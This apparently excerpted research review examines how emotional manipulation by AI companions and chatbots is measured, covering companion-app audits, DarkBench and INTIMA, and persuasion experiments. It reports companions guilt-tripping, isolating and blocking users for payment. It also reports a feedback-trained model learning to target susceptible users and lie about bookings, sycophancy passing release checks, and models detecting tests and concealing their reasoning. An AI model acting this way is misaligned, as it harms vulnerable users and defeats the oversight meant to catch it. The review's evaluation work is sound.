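Telling a character about a cancellation doesn't cancel the subscription. Users have to find the right page to do that, and the researchers found the information on how to unsubscribe unclear in every app except Nomi. An audit of the cancellation process alone would therefore favour Nomi, even though its character pleaded hardest. Evaluators should report the cancellation process and the character's pleading separately, because a company could fix one without changing the other.

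The AI Accountability Lab's brief goes further than the audit, saying that the choice of known dark patterns is enough to indicate what the designers intended, though it concedes that it is difficult to confirm whether the designs succeed in manipulating users. This claim about intent is too strong, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether some of the features were dark patterns, and a company may add daily rewards just because most mobile games have them. Internal documents like those in the Amazon case would be much better evidence of intent.

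### What people in relationships with chatbots describe

A walk-through by a new user can't show what happens after six months. Chen and Hiniker got closer by interviewing their 16 participants for about an hour each, then inviting them to share screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. They call the second part a diary study, although participants mostly looked back through old chats. Six participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so an audit limited to companion apps would have missed them.

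From these accounts, Chen and Hiniker develop the idea of a relationship-based deceptive pattern, an interface design that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships to make them act in the product's interests instead of their own. Confirmshaming is an early example. The definition is narrower than "dark pattern" and fits companion apps well, but applying it requires evidence that the user's interests suffered, which can be hard to get from a screenshot.

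The threat of suicide described earlier was the most extreme case, but several others were also serious. One woman's companion sent notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Another participant's companion kept accusing her of being unfaithful and turned every topic sexual, even after she told it she disliked this.

The clearest link to money comes from the account of a woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, leaving her to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay to continue. She lost money because she wanted to repair a relationship, which is what the definition describes. Her account doesn't establish whether the company intended this, since a model trained on romantic fiction might start arguments anyway. The company's logs could help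 answer that. If arguments were more common when free users were about to run out of messages, and less common among subscribers, romantic fiction would be an unlikely explanation.

Participants also described benefits. One said his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health, and he could talk to it about being autistic in a family that didn't understand. The woman whose companion accused her of being unfaithful had once sent it a photo while travelling alone. It recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented, but she no longer felt lonely. The same companion had comforted her and worn her down, and one overall rating of the app would have hidden both effects. Evaluators would learn more by asking about particular exchanges.

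Chen and Hiniker say that companions should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it. This would be fairly easy to measure in chat logs by checking who first raised romance. One participant's relationship began when her chatbot ended an essay for her by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. She welcomed the suggestion, so the measure would also have to record how the other side responded.

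*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which covers the same 16 people, reports that 13 had experienced conflict with their companion. This proportion can't be generalized to all users, partly because the interviewers asked directly about disagreements. Several of the 16 left their companions without much trouble. One man stopped needing his companion once his exams were over, and a woman who had turned to hers after a breakup lost interest as she recovered.

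*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, an earlier workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on interviews, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai. It describes seven types of pattern, including starting arguments, isolating users from other people and asking to be cared for. One companion answered a worry about a 9 o'clock curfew with "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt."

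One interviewee's companion often said things like "Don't abandon me". The interviewee sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad for erasing what it had said. A 15-minute experiment with strangers could easily miss this kind of guilt.

Hiniker and colleagues also suggest how companies could profit from each type. Some of these suggestions rest on what users said about paying, but others are speculation, such as an imagined advertisement for a premium companion who shares her darkest secrets. The 85 complete histories could provide firmer evidence, because nobody selected the most memorable parts. Researchers could count how often each pattern appears in them and check whether it becomes more common over the months.

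### A catalogue of 37 possible patterns

Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, started from existing research instead of particular apps. They collected dark patterns that researchers had described in websites, games, robots and other technologies, and discarded those that didn't apply to chatbots. They then worked out how each remaining pattern could appear in a chatbot, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the 37 patterns by theme.

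The group most closely related to emotion, "false social and emotional connection", includes cute or sexualised characters, pretended experiences and feelings, excessive agreement with the user, and appeals to guilt or shame. It also includes emotional appeals tailored to the user's history and attempts to exploit people at vulnerable moments.

Because the catalogue starts from existing research, it can include tactics that no user has yet reported. For example, a company could threaten to delete a companion's memories unless the user pays, though Joshi and colleagues say that nobody has observed this in chatbots. They also have no evidence that companies deliberately target users when they are vulnerable. Preparing for such tactics is sensible, but the 37 patterns in the catalogue are ones that could apply to chatbots, whether or not anyone has found them there.

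Some entries are also very broad. The catalogue counts a chatbot's false information as a dark pattern, even when it is only a technical failure. It also includes a chatbot that answers a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can be helpful and that the concern is persistent requests for personal information. An evaluator who used the catalogue as a checklist would have to decide where helpfulness ends, much as Rauh's annotators did.

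The examples that Joshi and colleagues take from other studies shouldn't count as new evidence. For guilt appeals, they rely on the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues and on a screenshot from Brigham and colleagues, in which a character in the app Cute AI pleads with the user not to "leave cruelly". The screenshot does add an app that the other audits didn't cover. Kohno, Qin and Brigham report in *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem* that the team walked through 30 apps and identified anthropomorphism and engagement mechanisms as a risk.

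The catalogue's most useful part may be its distinction between tactics that are always wrong and features that some people want. Joshi and colleagues say that companies should never play on users' emotions or target them when they are vulnerable. They object less to games and pretended experiences, provided that users understand these features and can turn them off.

They therefore recommend that companies make role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, offer a version without the emotional layer (possibly as the default), and show people how much time they spend in the app. The opt-in setting would also help evaluators, who would know whether a user had asked for a jealous character. It wouldn't settle every case, since someone who enjoys jealousy in a story may not want it when they are trying to go to bed.

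Joshi and colleagues also say that companies shouldn't use emotional language or refer to the user's bond with the chatbot when selling an upgrade. This is the easiest of their recommendations to check, because an evaluator only has to find every screen and message that contains a request for money and note whether the character appears and what it says. The Replika companion that talked about upgrading "together" would clearly fail this check.

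## Benchmarks that score a model's replies, and what they miss

Auditing companion apps by hand is slow, and the results soon go out of date. A benchmark is quicker. Evaluators send the same messages to many models and score the replies by a fixed rule, usually using a model as the judge. This measures how prone a model is to manipulate (propensity) but not whether the manipulation works (efficacy), because no human user reads the replies.

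### How DarkBench works

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six dark patterns. The researchers described each pattern, wrote some sample prompts by hand and had language models generate more in the same style. After reviewing the results and rewording some of them, they had 660 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, for a total of 9,240 replies. Three model judges then decided whether each reply contained the pattern its prompt was meant to provoke.

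Three of the six categories concern feelings or relationships. User retention means trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Anthropomorphism covers replies suggesting the chatbot is a person. Sycophancy means being even slightly untruthful to reinforce what the user already believes. The other three are favouring the developer's own products, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. These have little to do with emotion, so the benchmark's headline figure, dark patterns in 48% of replies, doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate users emotionally.

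The table below shows how often each judge found the three more emotional patterns, averaged over the 14 models. The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa for the judge's agreement with human annotators.

| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | 49% (0.62) | 73% (0.72) | 77% (0.66) |
| Anthropomorphism | 18% (0.75) | 40% (0.64) | 35% (0.69) |
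| Sycophancy | 4% (0.57) | 8% (0.27) | 13% (0.73) |

The main results match GPT-4o's column, so choosing a different judge would have cut the user retention rate from 77% to 49% for the same replies. Three people labelled 1,680 of the replies to check the judges. The published agreement figures imply that these people found user retention in about two-thirds of the relevant replies. By their standard, Claude was too lenient and the other two judges were too strict.

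Gemini was poor at detecting sycophancy. It agreed with the human annotators on 89% of replies, but caught only 35% of the cases they flagged.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. All three judges found user retention least often in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (12%, 42% and 41%) and most often in Llama 3 70B (87%, 93% and 97%). Newer models have long since replaced all 14, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

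### Is a warm yes manipulation?

In one of the benchmark's prompts, a user says the chatbot seems friendly and asks whether it could talk to them every day. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be "delighted" to and was always there to listen, which Kran and colleagues present as an example of the dark pattern. Their example of a good reply comes from Claude 3 Opus, which said it couldn't commit to talking every day because its role was to help many different people rather than form ongoing relationships.

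Llama's reply claims a feeling that nobody has good reason to think Llama has, but is otherwise hard to fault. The user asked for daily chats, the reply didn't press them to agree to more, and the chatbot probably would be available every day. Opus's refusal is less accurate about availability, since helping other people doesn't stop a chatbot from talking to this user every day. Opus's reply also included "I really enjoy having nice conversations with humans like yourself", which is the same kind of claim as Llama's "delighted".

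Warmly agreeing to a request isn't manipulation on its own, because it doesn't bypass or override anyone's judgement. Later replies would be much better evidence, because they could show whether the chatbot complains when the user misses a day or discourages them from seeing a friend instead of chatting.

DarkBench doesn't test how chatbots respond when users try to leave, because its user retention prompts all come from people seeking friendship or support. Kran and colleagues also decided not to cover confirmshaming, partly because they thought chatbots rarely used emotional manipulation of that kind. The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that it is not rare in companion apps.

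A high user retention score therefore shows that a model acts like a friend when a lonely person asks it to. This behavior is worth studying because it could encourage emotional dependence in some people, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it does.

### Benchmarks of companionship and boundaries

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the original benchmark to 10 categories and 2,088 test items in Chinese and English. The team tested nearly 40 models and found significant risks of manipulation in the reasoning that some models show users before answering. This is a new place for manipulation to appear, and users may trust what look like a chatbot's private thoughts more than its reply.

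Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) focused on companionship in *INTIMA*. They drew up a list of user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. They then used language models to turn 31 of these behaviours into 368 prompts. A single model judge, Qwen-3, rated each reply for traits that reinforce companionship, such as human-like emotion, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as encouraging the user to talk to other people.

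All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. That conclusion fits Claude better than o3-mini. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who were struggling. With those users, o3-mini set noticeably more.

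A reply that sets fewer boundaries may not be worse, either. When a user described anxiety and depression, Phi-4 suggested seeing a mental health professional and Claude said that it was "completely okay to not be okay", and many people would want to hear both.

Companies and researchers don't always agree on what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) recommends an answer to someone who prefers talking to AI over real people. In it, the chatbot says that it is "really glad" the user enjoys their chats, that it wants to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and that it can be there "anytime". It ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. Kaffee and colleagues mark very similar phrases in one of o3-mini's replies as encouraging companionship, and they count follow-up questions as a possible retention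 strategy. An evaluator using their benchmark, INTIMA, would probably mark OpenAI's answer as both encouraging companionship and maintaining boundaries, and any single score would depend on how the evaluator weighed the two.

More recent benchmarks simulate whole conversations. *EIBench* (2026) found that models support users and build rapport well, but struggle to maintain boundaries when a simulated user pressures them. *CompanionBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests in which more warmth always earned a higher score, and notes that few benchmarks reward challenging a user at the right moment. A model trained to score well on those earlier tests could learn to agree with everything.

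The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the largest of these projects, covers ten leading models, 809 metrics and 48,540 conversations. According to the MIT Media Lab, which leads the project with several partners, models showed helpful behaviour in 69% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53%. These figures also cover subjects such as creativity and learning, so they aren't rates of manipulation. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had six per metric, which is too few to estimate how often it shows any one behaviour. The results are more useful for finding a model's weak areas.

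### How training can produce manipulation that nobody designed

Companies often improve a model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. A user's thumbs-up is a tempting reward because it costs the company nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from it.

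The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then let it talk to the simulated users again.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. When a booking system failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to discourage people from taking the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

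In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned it. The more important experiment made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model received a short background description of each user, which typically presented the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, because it picked up on other differences.

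An average score hides harm that is concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and a model encourages self-destructive behaviour in all 20 of them and in nobody else. Its failure rate is 2%, the same as that of a model that gives such encouragement at random in one conversation in 50. But a susceptible user of the first model gets harmful encouragement every time. As with gambling losses, the evaluator has to look at the worst-affected group separately.

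The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on public benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. These benchmarks missed the manipulation because their prompts didn't contain the cues that set it off.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

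The experiments used simulated users and conversations of only one or two exchanges, so they show what this kind of training can do, not how often commercial chatbots target vulnerable people. But the same result could occur if only a small minority of real users reward replies that are bad for them, which seems quite likely.

### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

About five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

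The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings.

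The company had several chances to catch the problem:

- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off.

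OpenAI went ahead because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the company had just added to training, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). The rule made little difference because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

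### What OpenAI tests now

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, using a language model to check whether replies break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's definition is more useful than DarkBench's because it separates healthy use from exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

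The first results varied widely with the method. The updated GPT-5 scored 97% on OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version, so unwanted replies fell by 94%. In real use, OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer unwanted replies. The comparisons used different conversations and, in the clinicians' case, a different baseline, so the results don't contradict each other, but the 97% score would be very misleading on its own.

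OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. Their experience would barely affect an average over all users.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also testing its chatbots in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.5% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI describes Sol as largely comparable to the earlier model on these tests, apart from a significant drop in the self-harm score. It saw no increase in unwanted replies when it tried Sol with real users.

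High scores per message can still leave many conversations with a problem. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies would be

1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 20% for GPT-5.5 Instant

1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Ordinary users also don't usually try to provoke failures. But the calculation shows why companies should also publish the share of conversations that contain a failure.

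OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests designed for users under 18. OpenAI warns that these tests use unusually difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

### Making the tests harder to pass by accident

Testing only single messages is the easiest weakness to fix. DarkBench and INTIMA end each test after one reply, so they cannot show a chatbot becoming possessive over time. Simulated users make longer tests possible but introduce their own errors. A model playing a lonely person may give in too easily or never get bored. Using simulated users for training as well as testing is riskier still. *EIBench* describes a training method that rewards a model for improving a simulated user's emotional state and the relationship between them, and it raised scores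 considerably. Williams and colleagues also rewarded a model for how users responded, and this produced manipulation, so anyone using such a method should check what the model learned to do to get the reward.

Judges that mistake warmth for manipulation are harder to fix. *CogManip* (2026) tries to separate the two by counting exaggerated empathy or unrealistic praise as manipulation only if the model's written reasoning shows that the model is using it to advance a goal. This protects harmless friendliness, but the reasoning may misstate the model's purpose. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model's reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a judge looking for a selfish purpose would have missed most of that advice.

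With paired prompts, an evaluator doesn't have to guess the purpose behind a reply. The evaluator could send two versions of the request for daily chats, one from someone with a busy social life and one from someone who has started cancelling plans with friends to talk to the chatbot. A good model could be equally warm to both, but should mention the friends in the second case. The evaluator would then score the difference between the two replies rather than how warm either one is. Pairs can also show whether a model treats susceptible users differently, if the prompts include the right cue. Williams and colleagues note that the surest way to find such behaviour is to test the model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the company can do.

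Human calibration means checking a judge's labels against labels from people. In *AttuneBench* (2026), people talk to a chatbot and label each turn of their own conversation. The researchers then compare models' assessments with those labels. This is much better than asking strangers to guess how a user felt. But people can enjoy a reply that is bad for them, as the GPT-4o trial showed, so an evaluator also needs outside opinions.

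The outside clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 at 74% agreement if they judged half of the replies unwanted, but 0.19 if they judged a fifth unwanted. Using a model judge can make ratings very consistent with one definition, but experts can still disagree about what that definition should be.

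Some models also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI checks for this in Astra by looking for written reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. But the same system card says Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning reveals, so a lack of such comments is weak evidence that it hasn't detected a test. Evaluators can make tests less obvious by using ordinary messages, such as a plain goodbye, and can compare the results with the model's behavior in real use.

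The last gap is that these benchmarks test a model, which may behave differently inside an app. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the extra safeguards in its products, which may make ChatGPT look less safe than it is. But a companion app built on the same model could behave worse than the model did in tests if the app's instructions tell it to play a jealous girlfriend.

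HumaneBench measures how well chatbots protect users' wellbeing. Its researchers tested 15 models with their default behaviour, with instructions to put people's wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most of the models behaved safely by default. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that most did better when told to protect users, but two-thirds became harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. Only four, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, still protected users under that instruction.

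A company is more likely to tell a chatbot "never let the user get bored" than to openly tell it to ignore users' wellbeing. A model's default score doesn't show how it would respond to such an instruction. An evaluator assessing a companion app should therefore test the app itself, or get its character prompts from the company and run the same conversations with and without them.

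## Persuasion experiments: does manipulative language change what people do?

Testing whether a chatbot's guilt appeals work requires an experiment with people, because a benchmark can only count the appeals. Google DeepMind ran nine such experiments with 10,101 participants and published them in March 2026 as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Other teams have tested chatbots with hidden aims, or compared the arguments chatbots use to change political opinions. Hardly any of this work involves companionship, but it tests whether more manipulation leads to more influence.

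### Nine studies of one model

The DeepMind studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. In the policy studies, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

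About a third of the participants chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third chatted with a version that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers also told this version not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group turned over information cards instead of chatting, and the cards also favoured one side.

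The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. A model judge checked every reply in the policy studies for these cues.

Participants could then act on their final view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some of a small cash bonus to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. The table below, calculated mostly from the published counts, shows how many people who started on the other side switched to the promoted one, and how many of all participants gave up some of their bonus to support their choice.

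| Subject | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy | Gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Gave money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Gave money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots did best in finance. After people talked to the manipulative version, the share who switched rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double, although the reported odds ratio was 3.44. In public policy, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards, but not significantly more donations. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate was no better than the cards.

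Some of these differences may come from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the policy or finance cards did. The cards are also a poor control for manipulation because, unlike the chatbots, they aren't conversational. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A chatbot that argued openly and honestly for the risky fund might also have been more persuasive than the cards.

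The results also varied by country, and participants in India differed most. On policy and health, they were more likely to sign up or give money, although their existing views strengthened less. The researchers conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. That caution is sensible, but their test combined the chatbot groups with the control group, so it shows only that people in the three countries responded differently to the whole exercise, including the cards. It does not show that manipulation works better in one of them.

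### Did more manipulation work better?

The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% from the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any policy outcome.

This doesn't show that the cues had no effect. If the cues were spread evenly across replies, someone who received five replies had an 84% chance of seeing at least one from the first version (1 − 0.697⁵) and a 37% chance from the second (1 − 0.912⁵). Many people in the second group would therefore have seen manipulative cues too. With samples of this size, the true difference in the share of people who switched sides could also be anything from slightly below zero to almost 10 percentage points.

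In health, the version told to manipulate clearly changed more minds. In finance, it also strengthened more people's existing preferences (49% compared with 42%). We can't be sure the cues were responsible, because the researchers counted them only in the policy studies and the two versions may also have differed in honesty. Still, it is much safer to conclude that more cues don't reliably produce larger effects than to conclude that manipulative language doesn't work.

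The cue counts are uncertain. The judge labelled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set of replies. In a small sample of the harder replies, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance, and agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below 0. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since the same judge labelled both sets of replies, but neither figure is precise.

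The researchers also checked which cues were associated with changes of mind. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. (These are corrected results, published after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.) A chatbot may appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting, so the results don't establish that guilt backfires.

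In conversations about giving to charity, *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. People donated in 56% of conversations without a guilt appeal, 46% of those where guilt first appeared early, 34% where it first appeared in the middle and 16% where it first appeared late. Only the 16% rate differed significantly from 56%. If persuaders use guilt as a last resort, few donations would follow late guilt appeals even if the appeals did not discourage giving.

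Researchers can test whether manipulative language changes what people do by deciding in advance when a chatbot will use it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot used dark patterns at fixed points in the conversation and then offered the user a choice, such as which hotel to book. The chatbot generated its own wording, so it could still respond to what the user said. Other choices followed neutral replies, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. An evaluator could randomize which choices follow a guilt appeal and compare what users choose after guilt appeals with what they choose after neutral replies.

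Automatic detectors have also done poorly at predicting belief change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied four existing methods of scoring manipulation or persuasion to 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. This was a somewhat unfair test of the detectors because it ignored the direction of the change, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's suggestion counted the same as someone who moved towards it by the same amount.

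Unlike the DeepMind results, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that replies with stronger manipulative framing had larger effects in an experiment with 120 people. But its main outcome is an index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, so an emotional message could raise the score without changing what anyone did. The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the strength of the framing and this index. This evidence is too weak to outweigh the DeepMind results.

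### Hidden aims with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a chatbot needs a list of psychological tactics to manipulate people. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions to make with advice from GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

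One chatbot was meant to help participants. Another had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of tactics, including charm and guilt trips. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| Chatbot | Harmful shifts, products | Harmful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
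| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful chatbot, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.)

The list of tactics made no measurable difference to these shifts, which shows that a company wouldn't need to write one. But the chatbot without the list was also instructed to consider the user's emotions and personality weaknesses, so it may have used similar tactics anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hidden aim works without any emotional tactics.

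The gap between the helpful and manipulative chatbots also overstates the effect of manipulation. The helpful chatbot steered people toward the best option, so people with a manipulative one both received bad advice and missed good advice. A group that decided without a chatbot would have separated these effects. Sabour and colleagues also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift.

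The chatbot with the list of tactics seldom used guilt. On emotional problems, it used guilt trips in 5.1% of its replies and tried to make the user feel good in 45.8%. Around three-quarters or more of participants called each manipulative chatbot helpful. In the product decisions, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. The tactics may therefore have made people more likely to suspect the chatbot without making it more effective.

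If manipulation depends on staying hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw warnings that named the tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's aim. But people who learn that an adviser is working against them will discount what it says, including good advice. Putting similar warnings on an honest chatbot would show how much of the effect is general distrust.

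Disclosing a commercial motive may do much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot would promote certain products and labelled those products as sponsored. Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning. Telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion reduced the share to 40.7%, perhaps because it couldn't push as hard while being subtle. Advertising labels alone are therefore unlikely to protect users of companion apps from a sales pitch by a character they like.

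### When information does the persuading

The political experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 were much larger, with 76,977 UK adults talking to chatbots about 707 issues. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values, and compared each with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

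The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction. Personalising the arguments added only about 0.4 points on average. The number of checkable claims in the conversations explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

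A large and lasting change of mind can therefore come from reasons people can check, though these may not be good reasons. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made it persuasive, since telling another model to make things up did not significantly change how persuasive that model was. But someone who changes their mind after hearing 20 claims, several of them false, has been misled without any appeal to their emotions.

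Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, across two experiments with 14,779 people. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used new participants and strategies. The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

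The second experiment compared eight strategies, including vivid appeals to empathy and outrage, and asking people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing. All eight increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. Providing information about the issue again did very well at changing attitudes, but it increased signing the least. Neither of these emotional strategies was among the top three, though the top strategy combined all the others and could include emotional appeals.

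The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. But they had only eight strategies to compare, so their estimate of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a very strong positive one. The result for information is more convincing, because in both experiments its advantage in changing attitudes did not carry over to signatures.

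The chatbots affected signing most among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, users who are already fond of a companion app's character may be easy to keep in a conversation without any change in their opinion of it, and an evaluator who measured only opinions would miss such an effect.

### Why a failed guilt trip still counts

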